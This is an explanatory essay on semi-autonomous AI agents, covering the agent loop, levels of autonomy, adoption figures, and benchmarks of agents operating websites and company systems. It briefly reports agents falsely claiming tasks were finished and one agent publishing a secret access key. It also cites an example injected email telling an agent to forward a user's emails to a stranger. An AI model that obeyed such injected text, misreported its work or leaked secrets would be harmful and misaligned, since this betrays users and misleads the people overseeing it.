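# AI agents on the public internet and in company networks: what widespread use requires

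## What semi-autonomous agents are and what they were thought to lack

A semi-autonomous AI agent is a language model that takes actions in websites, applications or company systems toward a goal a person has set. It works through many steps alone and checks in with that person only occasionally. A language model by itself only produces text, so it can describe how to book a restaurant but can't make the booking. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop with other software. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it stops.

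Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research in *Defining AI Agents* and found no accepted definition of "agent"; people use the word both for a program that calls a tool and for one that pursues an objective over many steps. OpenAI emphasizes that the system works independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. A more practical test is whether the system runs in a loop, and engineers at both companies use this test when they explain how their products work.

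### The loop, followed through one task

Suppose someone asks an agent to find and book a room for a dinner of forty people on a Friday in March, for under $2,000. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent works, and an agent booking the dinner would work in much the same way. The software around the model assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools (say a web search, a browser and a calendar) and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a search for private dining rooms. If it requests the search, the software runs it, appends the results to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model.

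The next request might open a restaurant's page, which lists a capacity of thirty. Another restaurant has the space but shows prices only after an enquiry, so the model requests that the browser fill in the form. Each pass adds an action and its result to the text. The loop ends when the model writes a message instead of requesting another tool. That message could be a confirmation or a question, such as whether the budget is firm, given that the only free room costs $2,200.

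This stopping rule doesn't check that a booking exists. The loop ends when the model writes a message, even a mistaken one. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, therefore stressed that an agent needs evidence from its environment at every step, such as the output of a tool. It also mentioned external limits, such as a maximum number of passes through the loop.

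Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account in one call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back, and the text they add can fill the window. The restaurant's words also end up in the same prompt as the customer's instructions, which is harmless unless someone writes a page to influence the agent.

### Model, harness, script and chatbot

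Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the software that provides the control loop, executes tools and manages turns, so that the model can keep acting without human intervention. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also includes memory and error recovery in the harness, and treats the agent as the model and the harness together. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails a model works under, and lists the tools and the environment as separate components.

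Because the harness is separate from the model, a developer can add a rule to it, such as never paying a deposit without confirmation, without changing the model. But as Anthropic points out, attackers can also exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of what distinguishes one product from another must therefore lie outside the model. Twenty of the agents supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, which Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation.

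A plain chatbot would answer the dinner request with suggestions and perhaps a draft email, but leave the booking to the user. A fixed script would open the three websites its programmer chose, read the price from the expected place and submit a form. It would do this the same way every time, so it would probably fail if one of the sites moved its prices. Anthropic's developer guide describes something in between, called a workflow, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps and a language model carries them out. An agent chooses the sequence itself. The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because they are more predictable, and agents for problems where nobody can predict how many steps are needed. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

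The line between agents and chatbots has blurred. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of autonomous agents, says chatbots differ from agents in lacking tools and persistent state. But Staufer and colleagues describe chat products in which the same window is used for everything from answering a question to acting on websites unsupervised, so users may not anticipate which requests will lead to real actions.

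### Who plans, who approves and who can stop the work

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents by the role they leave to the user. Its five levels range from an agent that waits for instructions to one that accepts no instructions after the first.

| The user's role | Who plans | When the agent turns to the user | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Before carrying out anything it suggests | The user controls the whole workflow |
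| Collaborator | Both, often by editing a shared plan | Frequently, as they divide the work | By taking over the agent's part at any time |
| Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | For preferences, expertise and direction | By pausing it and requesting changes |
| Approver | The agent | For consequential actions, passwords and obstacles it cannot resolve | By refusing approval |
| Observer | The agent | Never | Only with an emergency off-switch |

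"Semi-autonomous" describes the middle rows of the table. A dinner's host acting as an approver would hear from the agent when it was ready to pay the deposit, while a host acting as an observer would hear only when the restaurant sent its confirmation.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. A very capable agent can be designed to ask before each step, and a weak one can run unattended if its job is narrow enough. Existing products partly support this. Staufer and colleagues place Perplexity's ordinary chat at the collaborator level and its Deep Research mode at the observer level. Browser agents in their index are mostly at the top two levels. People configure company agents closely, but many then run on triggers such as an incoming email, with nobody involved in the execution. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026)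 adds that low autonomy in high-stakes work is often intentional, because checkpoints keep a human accountable for the decision.

Still, I doubt the separation is complete, and the trouble sits at exactly the levels that make an agent semi-autonomous.

An approver-level agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, a problem Feng and colleagues list among their open questions. A developer can decide that an agent should ask for help, but whether it asks at the right moment depends on the model's judgement. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, found that they handled these sub-tasks alone but could not reliably tell when a task was beyond their ability or when to defer to their owner.

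Stopping an agent is simpler. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop option, and some company platforms offered only a switch that stopped all agents at once.

### Open environments

An open environment changes while the agent works, is not fully known in advance, and contains people with their own aims. Xu and colleagues treat openness as a matter of degree, which depends on how fully the relevant objects, information, interfaces and rules are specified beforehand and how much the agent must discover along the way. A test with all the files in one folder is nearly closed. The dinner booking is more open because the agent has to find the restaurants, their prices and their forms, and somebody else may book a free room in the meantime.

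On the public web, the main difficulty is that agents deal with strangers. Anyone can publish a page, including a fraudulent one, and even honest sites have an interest in what the visitor buys. Staufer and colleagues point out that website operators may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms with it. The web's existing convention for automated visitors, a file called robots.txt, dates from a time when those visitors indexed pages and did not make purchases.

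A company intranet, the private network of an organisation's files and applications, keeps most strangers out. Staufer and colleagues call the internal databases and customer records in which one such product works a natural sandbox, because they limit its effects on the outside world. But those records are private, so a leak can do more damage, and much of what an employee knows about handling them may not be written down. In a mild example from Anthropic, an agent submits receipts from a business trip, and the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap or what other rules might apply, so it asks whether it should look up the expense policy on the shared drive. That policy is written down, but other requirements may not be, such as a finance director wanting a phone call before any large claim.

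The two settings also overlap, because outsiders send email to company inboxes. Anthropic's example of an attack is such an email, with an instruction to forward the last ten emails to a stranger.

### From early experiments to Newman's list

Agents of this kind have a short history. Xu and colleagues trace the research on tool use from Toolformer and API-Bank to Gorilla, 2023 projects in which language models began to call outside software as well as produce text. Commercial products followed, among them Cognition's programming agent Devin and, in January 2025, OpenAI's browser agent Operator. The policy organisation interface credited both with limited autonomy. A forum essay, *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, said, based on anecdote rather than measurement, that such agents still regularly failed to book a round-trip flight with seat selection.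 By the end of 2025 the browser agents on sale included ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity Comet, and 24 of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index had appeared or gained major agent features in the previous two years.

On 6 January 2025, shortly before Operator's release, Steve Newman, who writes the blog *Am I Stronger Yet?*, set out what agents lacked in the essay *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025). Newman wanted signs by which the public could tell whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. Newman defined AGI as AI that could take over more than 95% of economic activity from people at a competitive cost, including jobs that do not exist yet. The essay describes the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that Newman could defend, and uses the differences between them as the signs to watch. Newman also posted it on the forum LessWrong as *What indicators should we watch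 to disambiguate AGI*.

On the slow path, models keep improving at self-contained problems with right and wrong answers, and people learn to separate such problems from the rest of their work and hand them over. The gain stays modest because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. If AI speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Speeding up half the job tenfold makes the whole job about 1.8 times as fast, and even a thousandfold speedup of that half leaves the total just under 2. On this path agents do not help with the remaining half, because they struggle to find the information a task needs, to move between subtasks and to decide when the plan should change. On the fast path, agents become widely useful in 2026. Even then, Newman found it hard to imagine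 AGI before the end of 2028 without a run of lucky breakthroughs.

Besides successful agents, Newman looked for reasoning that carries over from mathematics and code to questions without clear answers, continued growth in spending on data centres, new techniques on the scale of the first reasoning models, and work that does not fit neatly into a chat session. The essay's example of such work is a request to draft the next marketing campaign. An agent would have to search internal sources for information on the product, the audience, the brand guidelines and the results of past campaigns.

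The entry on agents calls for widespread adoption in open environments, "such as the public Internet (or at least a company intranet)", and makes three demands:

- **Coherent pursuit of a goal over long periods.** Planning must hold together and adapt over stretches that grow to several hours and seem likely to reach months.
- **Competence without clear answers.** The agent must complete tasks and subtasks that no answer key can mark right or wrong.
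- **Resistance to trickery and scams.** It must be strong enough that the weakness "is not impeding their adoption".

The last demand is unusual because the resistance it requires depends on what users will put up with. Agents could meet it while remaining fairly easy to fool, provided the losses stayed tolerable or somebody else bore them.

Newman thought the reasoning models of the time were weak at questions without clear answers, but acknowledged that the evidence was "vibes", OpenAI's own description of where its model had improved, and some half-remembered benchmarks. Newman expected progress on more or less everything on the list by 2026 if AGI was near, but allowed that great speed and breadth of knowledge might make up for one or two shortfalls, so the list is not a set of strict preconditions.

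A commenter on LessWrong argued that scaled-up versions of existing methods might automate most research engineering inside an AI company, and that progress could then accelerate without the breakthroughs Newman thought necessary. Another replied that computing power and research judgement, not engineering labour, held progress back. If the first commenter is right, agents could transform AI research before people can trust them to use a stranger's website. The list would then be a weaker forecast of AGI, but the three demands would still describe what ordinary users need.

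Newman grew less sure of the underlying cause. In *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, from August 2025, Newman listed memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as debatable candidates, and wrote that something was missing without knowing what it was. The gap itself is still disputed. Wiblin (2026), in an episode of the *80,000 Hours* podcast recorded in July, counted the difference between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

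Newman treated inertia, regulatory friction and entrenched interests separately from the list. If they slowed adoption while AI development itself continued, that would reveal little about how near AGI was. But these obstacles matter to a firm deciding whether to let an agent spend its money. Even if an agent met all three demands, it would need permission to act and a way to show other parties whom it represents, and someone would have to settle who pays for its mistakes.

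## How widely agents are used and how long they work alone

One of Newman's signs was "widespread adoption" of agents. Whether that had happened by late 2026 depends on whether one counts the people who use agents, the firms that use them, the tools developers have built for them, or the time agents work before somebody steps in. These counts can differ, since a firm may report having agents when a single team runs one, and a developer may publish a tool that no agent ever calls. For occupations, *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) similarly separates what AI can do from what somebody has made available, what workers use, and what they have committed to handing over.

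Most of the data comes from companies that sell agents, because they hold the logs.

### People

OpenAI has published the largest user count. On 2 June, it reported in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) that its programming agent Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, about 20% of them knowledge workers rather than developers. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) gave the figure as over 35 million at OpenAI's developer day at the end of September. The latest total is over 40 million, from 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) in mid-October.

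The June and October figures count different things, so the apparent eightfold rise in under five months is not a like-for-like comparison. In July OpenAI folded the Codex desktop app into ChatGPT's and began to report Codex users together with those of ChatGPT Work, a sister product for research, files and other office tasks. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) complained at the time that OpenAI had not explained what "active" meant or how many of the new users were existing ChatGPT customers trying a new feature. The September figure is clearly a count of weekly users. ChatGPT as a whole then had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so the two agent products had about 3% as many.

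Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used a clearer definition. They calculated what share of everyone active on ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days up to 11 June 2026 had used Codex at least once. They also measured how much of the text these people generated came from Codex.

| Type of account | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of generated text |
|---|---|---|
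| Individual | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisation | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

In mid-2026 a small group of people used agents very heavily, and the same was true inside firms. The average engineer with an organisational account generated 26.8% of their text in Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all the text engineers generated. The average legal user generated 1.9% of their text in Codex.

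All of these numbers come from OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) stressed in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, and OpenAI employees and paid contractors wrote the study. Codex use is also an imperfect measure of agent use. About 60% of Codex turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop) called an outside tool, but so did about 22% of ChatGPT turns, so some people use an agent without opening Codex. The figure for OpenAI staff is best read as an upper extreme, since they have no usage limits and plenty of training.

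### The public web

Codex users mostly ask for software work, so data on their use is weak evidence about the open internet that Newman had in mind. The best evidence on that is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, by Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), researchers at Harvard and Perplexity. It covers the use of Perplexity's browser Comet from 9 July to 22 October 2025. The often-quoted "hundreds of millions" of interactions include ordinary questions that involved no agent. To break down how people used the agent, the researchers took a random sample of 100,000 of its users and classified all of their agent queries. These were queries where the assistant took control of the browser or acted in an application such as email, which excludes plain web searches.

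Productivity made up 36% of these queries and learning 21%, together the study's headline 57%. Of all queries, 55% were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. The most common single task was help with course exercises, followed by summarising research and editing documents. The ten most common tasks also included searching for products, but not buying them. Google's document tools, email, LinkedIn, YouTube and Amazon together accounted for 43% of queries, so agents were often working on a few familiar sites and in users' own accounts rather than across the open web.

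The study left out enterprise customers and covered mostly early adopters. People who got Comet on its first day made nine times as many agent queries each as those who joined when it opened to everyone. The researchers counted requests without checking whether the agent completed them.

*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of a report by the security vendor HUMAN Security, covers more than a quadrillion interactions in 2025 across some 1,200 customers. Agent traffic grew nearly 80-fold over the year but was still only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December. Nearly all the rest came from programs that collect pages for training or extract data such as prices. Product and search pages received 77% of agents' visits, and completed transactions were the smallest category. This fits the Comet results, though human shoppers also look at many pages for each purchase. The data covers only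 the sites of HUMAN's customers, and HUMAN can misclassify visitors that disguise what they are.

### Firms

Survey estimates of how many firms use agents vary widely. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. In November, EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reported that 79% of respondents to a survey by the services firm Genpact had agents in production. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) covered a survey by IBM and Oxford Economics in which 48% of 1,667 senior executives said that agents act across workflows.

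Much of the spread in these figures probably comes from how the questions were worded. A company with one agent in one department counts as having agents "in production". When Genpact asked about broad and consistent use across functions, the share dropped from 79% to 20%.

None of these surveys is a census of firms. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that McKinsey's 1,719 respondents were reporting on their own organisations, and that 36% of them worked at organisations above the billion-dollar threshold. Nearly nine in ten reported regular use of some kind of AI, but it would be misleading to read that as a figure for agents. Payment records are stronger evidence, but they also cover more than agents. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the US businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026, a figure that includes chatbot subscriptions.

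When surveys ask stricter questions, about a fifth of organisations report using agents, as do about two-fifths of large ones. Johnston and colleagues' figure of 17.3% is similar, but it measures the share of people rather than firms, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

### Tools

An agent can act only through its tools, so the supply of tools is an early sign of what agents might soon do. For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers, small programs that give agents access to a service such as a calendar or a browser. Developers had published these servers between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it or change something, and used download counts as a proxy for use. These counts were available for 3,854 servers with about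 42,500 tools.

Software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. The share of downloads going to tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months (the institute's summary gives 24% as the starting point). Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. According to the summary, also titled *How are AI Agents used?*, the number of servers able to make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later, many of them for cryptocurrency.

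A download does not show that an agent ever called the tool. Stein's data also leaves out tools that companies build privately, and it comes from places where programmers look for code, which may exaggerate software's share. There is some evidence that the data is a leading indicator, since an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar access into their products.

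### Time without intervention

How long agents work alone is the measure closest to Newman's demand for coherence over hours and months. The main study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which uses two sources. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's programming interface (API). The sample covers thousands of deployments, but Anthropic could see only single actions and could not join them into sessions. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the company could follow the work from start to finish and time each turn.

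The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months studied. But between October 2025 and early January 2026, the cut-off for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, which is the origin of the claim that autonomous working time nearly doubled in three months. The cut-off fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggested this was because the user base, which doubled between January and mid-February, had become more varied, and because people had returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

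People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers. Anthropic thinks they stop checking every step and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but the product asks for approval by default, so some users may only have got round to changing a setting, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. They are also unusually heavy users. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

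Claude Code sometimes stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). People most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

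Anthropic had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of each action in the API sample. Claude rated restaurant reservations near the low end for autonomy. It judged that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. People seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical.

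These averages make agents' actions look a little safer than they are. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Each call also counts equally, so a programming job with two hundred file edits has two hundred times the weight of a single bank transfer. The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible still amount to about 8,000 in this sample. However, several of the groups of actions that looked riskiest were probably security tests.

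Newer figures show heavier use, but they aren't quite an update of the 45-minute figure. In a later Anthropic report, with data up to April 2026, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week, but that is the time people spent using the tool, not the time it worked alone. Johnston and colleagues added up the running time of each user's Codex turns. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of running time on 11 June, and those at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours a day because they ran several agents at once. Running time was much lower outside OpenAI, where roughly two thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time.

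Both companies' measures also miss some of the longest unattended work, because Anthropic timed only interactive sessions and Johnston and colleagues left out batch jobs. By mid-2026, Claude Code and Codex could both pursue a standing goal or start work on a schedule without anyone present, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

### Why programming came first

Software work made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and it dominates Stein's downloads and the requests to Codex, mainly because people can run a program to see whether it works. Anthropic points out that a user can test, compare and review code before releasing it, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Users in those fields come to trust agents more slowly because they find out later, or never, whether that trust was deserved.

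Mistakes in code are also easier to undo than a mistaken email to a customer. Programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their files, so they can reverse a bad edit in a few minutes, as long as nobody has put it into a live system.

Programming also suits language models well because the work is text in files, and programmers already had typed commands to search, change and test it. Codex first appeared as a command-line program. Johnston and colleagues add that software work splits easily into separate pieces. The people building agents were also programmers, and presumably started with problems from their own work.

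Still, how far programming leads depends on what is counted. Counting tool calls favours programming, because one coding task can involve hundreds of them. The lead shrinks or disappears when researchers count requests from a broader public. No programming task was among the ten most common in Comet. The Star's *What are AI agents actually doing?* reports that Arena, a startup that tracks what people do with agents, found writing code made up about 17% of use and research about 10%. But Arena's users could not connect their agents to email, so that mix is not typical either.

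### Could agents already work alone for longer?

Anthropic concluded from its data that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, people's habits and caution would be a bigger obstacle to Newman's long-running agents than the models' limits. Anthropic offers three pieces of evidence, but none is conclusive.

The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests that something besides model capability was driving the growth. But better models alone could also produce a fairly smooth trend, because people don't all switch models or change their habits on release day, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average.

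Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is good evidence that the agent improved and that people responded by stepping in less, but it doesn't show that they were still stepping in too much.

The evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest Claude Code turns at that point lasted about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is a time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task rather than how long an agent runs, and Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable. An agent that works several times faster than a person might finish a five-hour task within 42 minutes, so there may be no gap between what agents can do and what users let them do. A 50% success rate is also a poor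 reason to leave an agent unsupervised. In Arena's data, agents wrongly reported a task as finished about 8% of the time, so it is reasonable for users to check the results.

Short turns may reflect short requests. Johnston and colleagues found that the first message in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. People hand over the large task first and then ask for small changes, and a change that takes 45 seconds is not evidence that they distrust the agent. Many interruptions supply information the agent lacked, and a more capable model might lack it too.

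The best evidence for some kind of overhang comes from OpenAI's data. The company's staff, business customers and individual users can all run Codex, but they use it to very different degrees. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone decided adoption, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. They point to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and whether anyone has time to review the output. Cost also matters, since OpenAI's staff face no usage limits. In the IBM survey, 75% of executives reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. Some of those delays will have been needless, but others will have prevented actions the firm would have regretted.

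Agents probably have unused capability, at least in software teams with good tests, but users granting too little autonomy is only one explanation and perhaps not the main one. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take a skilled person eight hours or more also rose quickly, from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The trend is more trustworthy than the exact levels, because a model estimated the hours from a 0.1% sample of users who had allowed training on their data.

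A direct test would randomly assign different default permissions to similar users and then compare the finished work, including the effort needed to check it and fix whatever went wrong. Usage logs can't replace such a test, because people choose which tasks to leave an agent alone with and presumably pick the ones they expect to go well.

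## How agents operate websites and company systems

An agent has to operate software designed for people, however much freedom it has. On a public website, it has to read pages and click buttons. Inside a company, it also has to work out which of several documents is right and who would know.

### One step on a web page

In the dinner example, one restaurant shows its prices only after an enquiry, so the agent has to fill in a form. The harness first gives the model a screenshot of the page, the page's code or its accessibility tree. The tree is a structured list of the page's controls that browsers produce for screen-reading software. For this form, it might list a text box labelled "Number of guests", a calendar and a button labelled "Send enquiry", each with a reference number and its current state.

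None of these views is complete. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that page code contains meaning that the pixels may obscure, while a screenshot preserves visual relationships that the tree lacks. A commercial page's code can also be very long, and most of it is unrelated to the form.

The model then picks a control. If it is working from the tree, it gives the control's reference number. If it is working from a screenshot, it must find "Send enquiry" on the screen and give its position, such as 640 pixels from the left and 410 from the top. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this ability on dense screens of professional software. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, reports a score of 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

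The model sends back code or a short command, such as to click at that position, type "40", scroll down or press Enter. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, all the models worked from screenshots. Claude models used Anthropic's ready-made commands, while the others wrote small pieces of code that moved the mouse and pressed keys. Some models could send several actions at once. With this option, Claude Opus 4.8 needed about 103 exchanges with the computer per task instead of 190, and it completed slightly more tasks (20.6% against 18.5%). But every action after the first relies on a view of the page that may be out of date.

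The harness carries out the action, waits (three seconds in these tests) and takes another screenshot. The agent has to judge from this screenshot whether the action had the intended effect.

### How a simple form goes wrong

Suppose the restaurant's form has a switch for lunch or dinner, with the chosen option in grey and the other in white. Dinner is already chosen, but an agent working from a screenshot may take white to mean "chosen" and click the switch, which changes the enquiry to lunch. The accessibility tree would prevent this mistake if the site's designer had labelled the switch properly. Otherwise the tree might list only two nameless buttons.

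Next, the agent tries to click a Friday in the calendar. A banner loads at the top of the page between the screenshot and the click and pushes the calendar down one row, so the click lands on the Friday a week earlier. A reference number from the tree would still point to the right date, unless the site had rebuilt the calendar in the meantime. *OSWorld 2.0* includes a booking task with a moving pop-up to test agents on this kind of change.

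Finally, the agent clicks "Send enquiry". The form rejects the enquiry because the phone number is missing, but the error message appears at the top of the page, out of view, and the visible part looks the same as before. A careless agent would tell the host that the enquiry had gone, or keep clicking, instead of scrolling up or looking for a confirmation email. Clicking again is risky because the page might just be slow, and if the first enquiry went through, the restaurant would receive two.

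The safest way to check whether an agent has completed a task is to look for a changed record. Xu and colleagues cite AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks in which a message counts as sent only if it is in the phone's database.

Dong and colleagues examined 122 runs in which agents had genuinely failed, and found that bad planning and poor checking were much more common causes than choosing the wrong control. Poor checking included stopping too early and repeating an action that had no effect. *OSWorld 2.0* found that the models it tested spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. An agent that reads screenshots perfectly could therefore still tell the host that it had sent an enquiry when it hadn't.

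### Screens, programming interfaces and MCP tools

The restaurant's booking system may also have a programming interface, a set of commands that other software can send it directly. The agent would then send the date, the number of guests and a phone number in one request, and get back either a booking number or an error.

MCP is a standard way to connect the agent to that interface. The restaurant's software supplier, or an outside programmer, writes an MCP server. When the harness connects, the server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The harness adds these tools to the others in the model's prompt. If the model requests the booking tool, the server calls the booking system's programming interface and returns the result. Any harness that supports MCP can use the same server, so nobody has to write a separate connection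 for every agent.

Screen operation covers far more software. Developers don't need to build an integration for every application if the agent can use it as a person does (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Agents can therefore use even old company portals that have no programming interface. An MCP server covers only the actions its author included, so it might let an agent book a table but not ask about a private room.

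Direct calls should be faster and cheaper, because one request can replace a dozen screens the model would otherwise read one by one. Good head-to-head measurements are harder to find. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, and averaged 150 tool calls and about $25 per task. Claude Opus 4.7, which divided its effort evenly between those methods and the screen, made at least 318 calls and cost about $34. But the models and their prices differ, so the method may not explain the gap. Screen operation is also getting faster. OpenAI estimated that Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task on a version of this test, compared with 75 for its predecessor.

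The two methods fail differently. A programming interface usually returns a clear error when a request is malformed, but it will accept a well-formed request for the wrong date. An agent using one may also miss warnings that a person would see. If the restaurant's page mentions a deposit for parties over thirty only beside the "Send" button, an agent that never opens the page won't see it. Similarly, in *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 did well on tasks with structured interfaces but less well when a constraint appeared only on the screen.

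OSWorld-MCP (2025) tests how agents with both options choose between them. Agents that waver may do worse. In *OSWorld 2.0*, MiniMax M3 wavered the most and scored zero on 45% of its runs, though it was also a weaker model in general.

### What is different inside a company

*OSWorld 2.0* includes an expenses claim that shows most of the difficulties of company work. The agent has to read a guide to find the right account codes, collect receipts and tickets from email, and match them to charges in a bank account. It must find the employee's details in an earlier claim because nobody provides them. A new email changes the claim while the agent is working. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

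Giving an agent access is often easier than getting it to use that access sensibly. An agent that works through an employee's account has all of that account's access rights, including to any folder that somebody shared too widely years ago, but it lacks the employee's sense of what to leave alone. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent uploaded a software project to a code-sharing site as asked, and published a secret access key that was in one of the project's files. The account had permission to read that file, but an experienced colleague would have known not to publish it.

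Company documents also contradict each other. A search for the travel policy may return two versions and an email that overrides both, and the newest file is not necessarily the one in force. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 39 of the 108 tasks involve outdated or conflicting information. These were among the tasks agents did worst on, along with those that required them to infer something unstated, keep track of many items or notice a change partway through.

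Some of the information an agent needs isn't written down, such as the finance director's wish for a phone call before any large claim. The agent has to notice that it is missing and ask. *OSWorld 2.0* tests this with a simulated user, a language model that answers questions from a fixed set of facts. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52% of the available credit on the six tasks that depend on this user, and GPT-5.5 earned 43%, but six tasks are too few to rank the two. The simulated user is also more helpful than most real users, because it always replies and never gives vague answers that assume the agent knows how things were done before.

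Most of the tasks (65%) require at least two applications. This makes mistakes harder to contain, because a wrong amount copied from an email into a spreadsheet is then entered in the claim form, where nothing shows that it is wrong.

### What the main tests have found

WebArena, one of the first widely used tests, was released in 2023 and tested agents on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The best agent at the time completed about 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people. TheAgentCompany, from December 2024, simulated a software firm where agents used internal sites and could message colleagues played by language models. The best agent completed about a quarter of the tasks. Both results are too old to describe current models.

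OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, gives agents tasks to complete on a working desktop computer. Its official page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, lists 369 tasks, most of which take a person a few minutes. People completed 72.4% of them, according to the tracking site gentic.news. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by August 2026 the best system had reached 90.2% on a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. Claude Fable 5, working from the screen alone, scored 86.0% in a single run, which doesn't measure the model's consistency.

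Agents have passed the human baseline, although the people who set it took the test before its makers repaired it. The research group Epoch AI says a near-perfect score means an agent can do simple tasks in popular open-source programs, such as adding page numbers to a document. Such tasks are useful but make up a small part of office work.

*OSWorld 2.0*, the successor from June 2026, has tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Each has about 27 checkpoints, and there are two ways to report the result. As Epoch AI explains, the strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each one. The difference is large:

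| System | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Original tests, June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | Only tasks that work without internet access |
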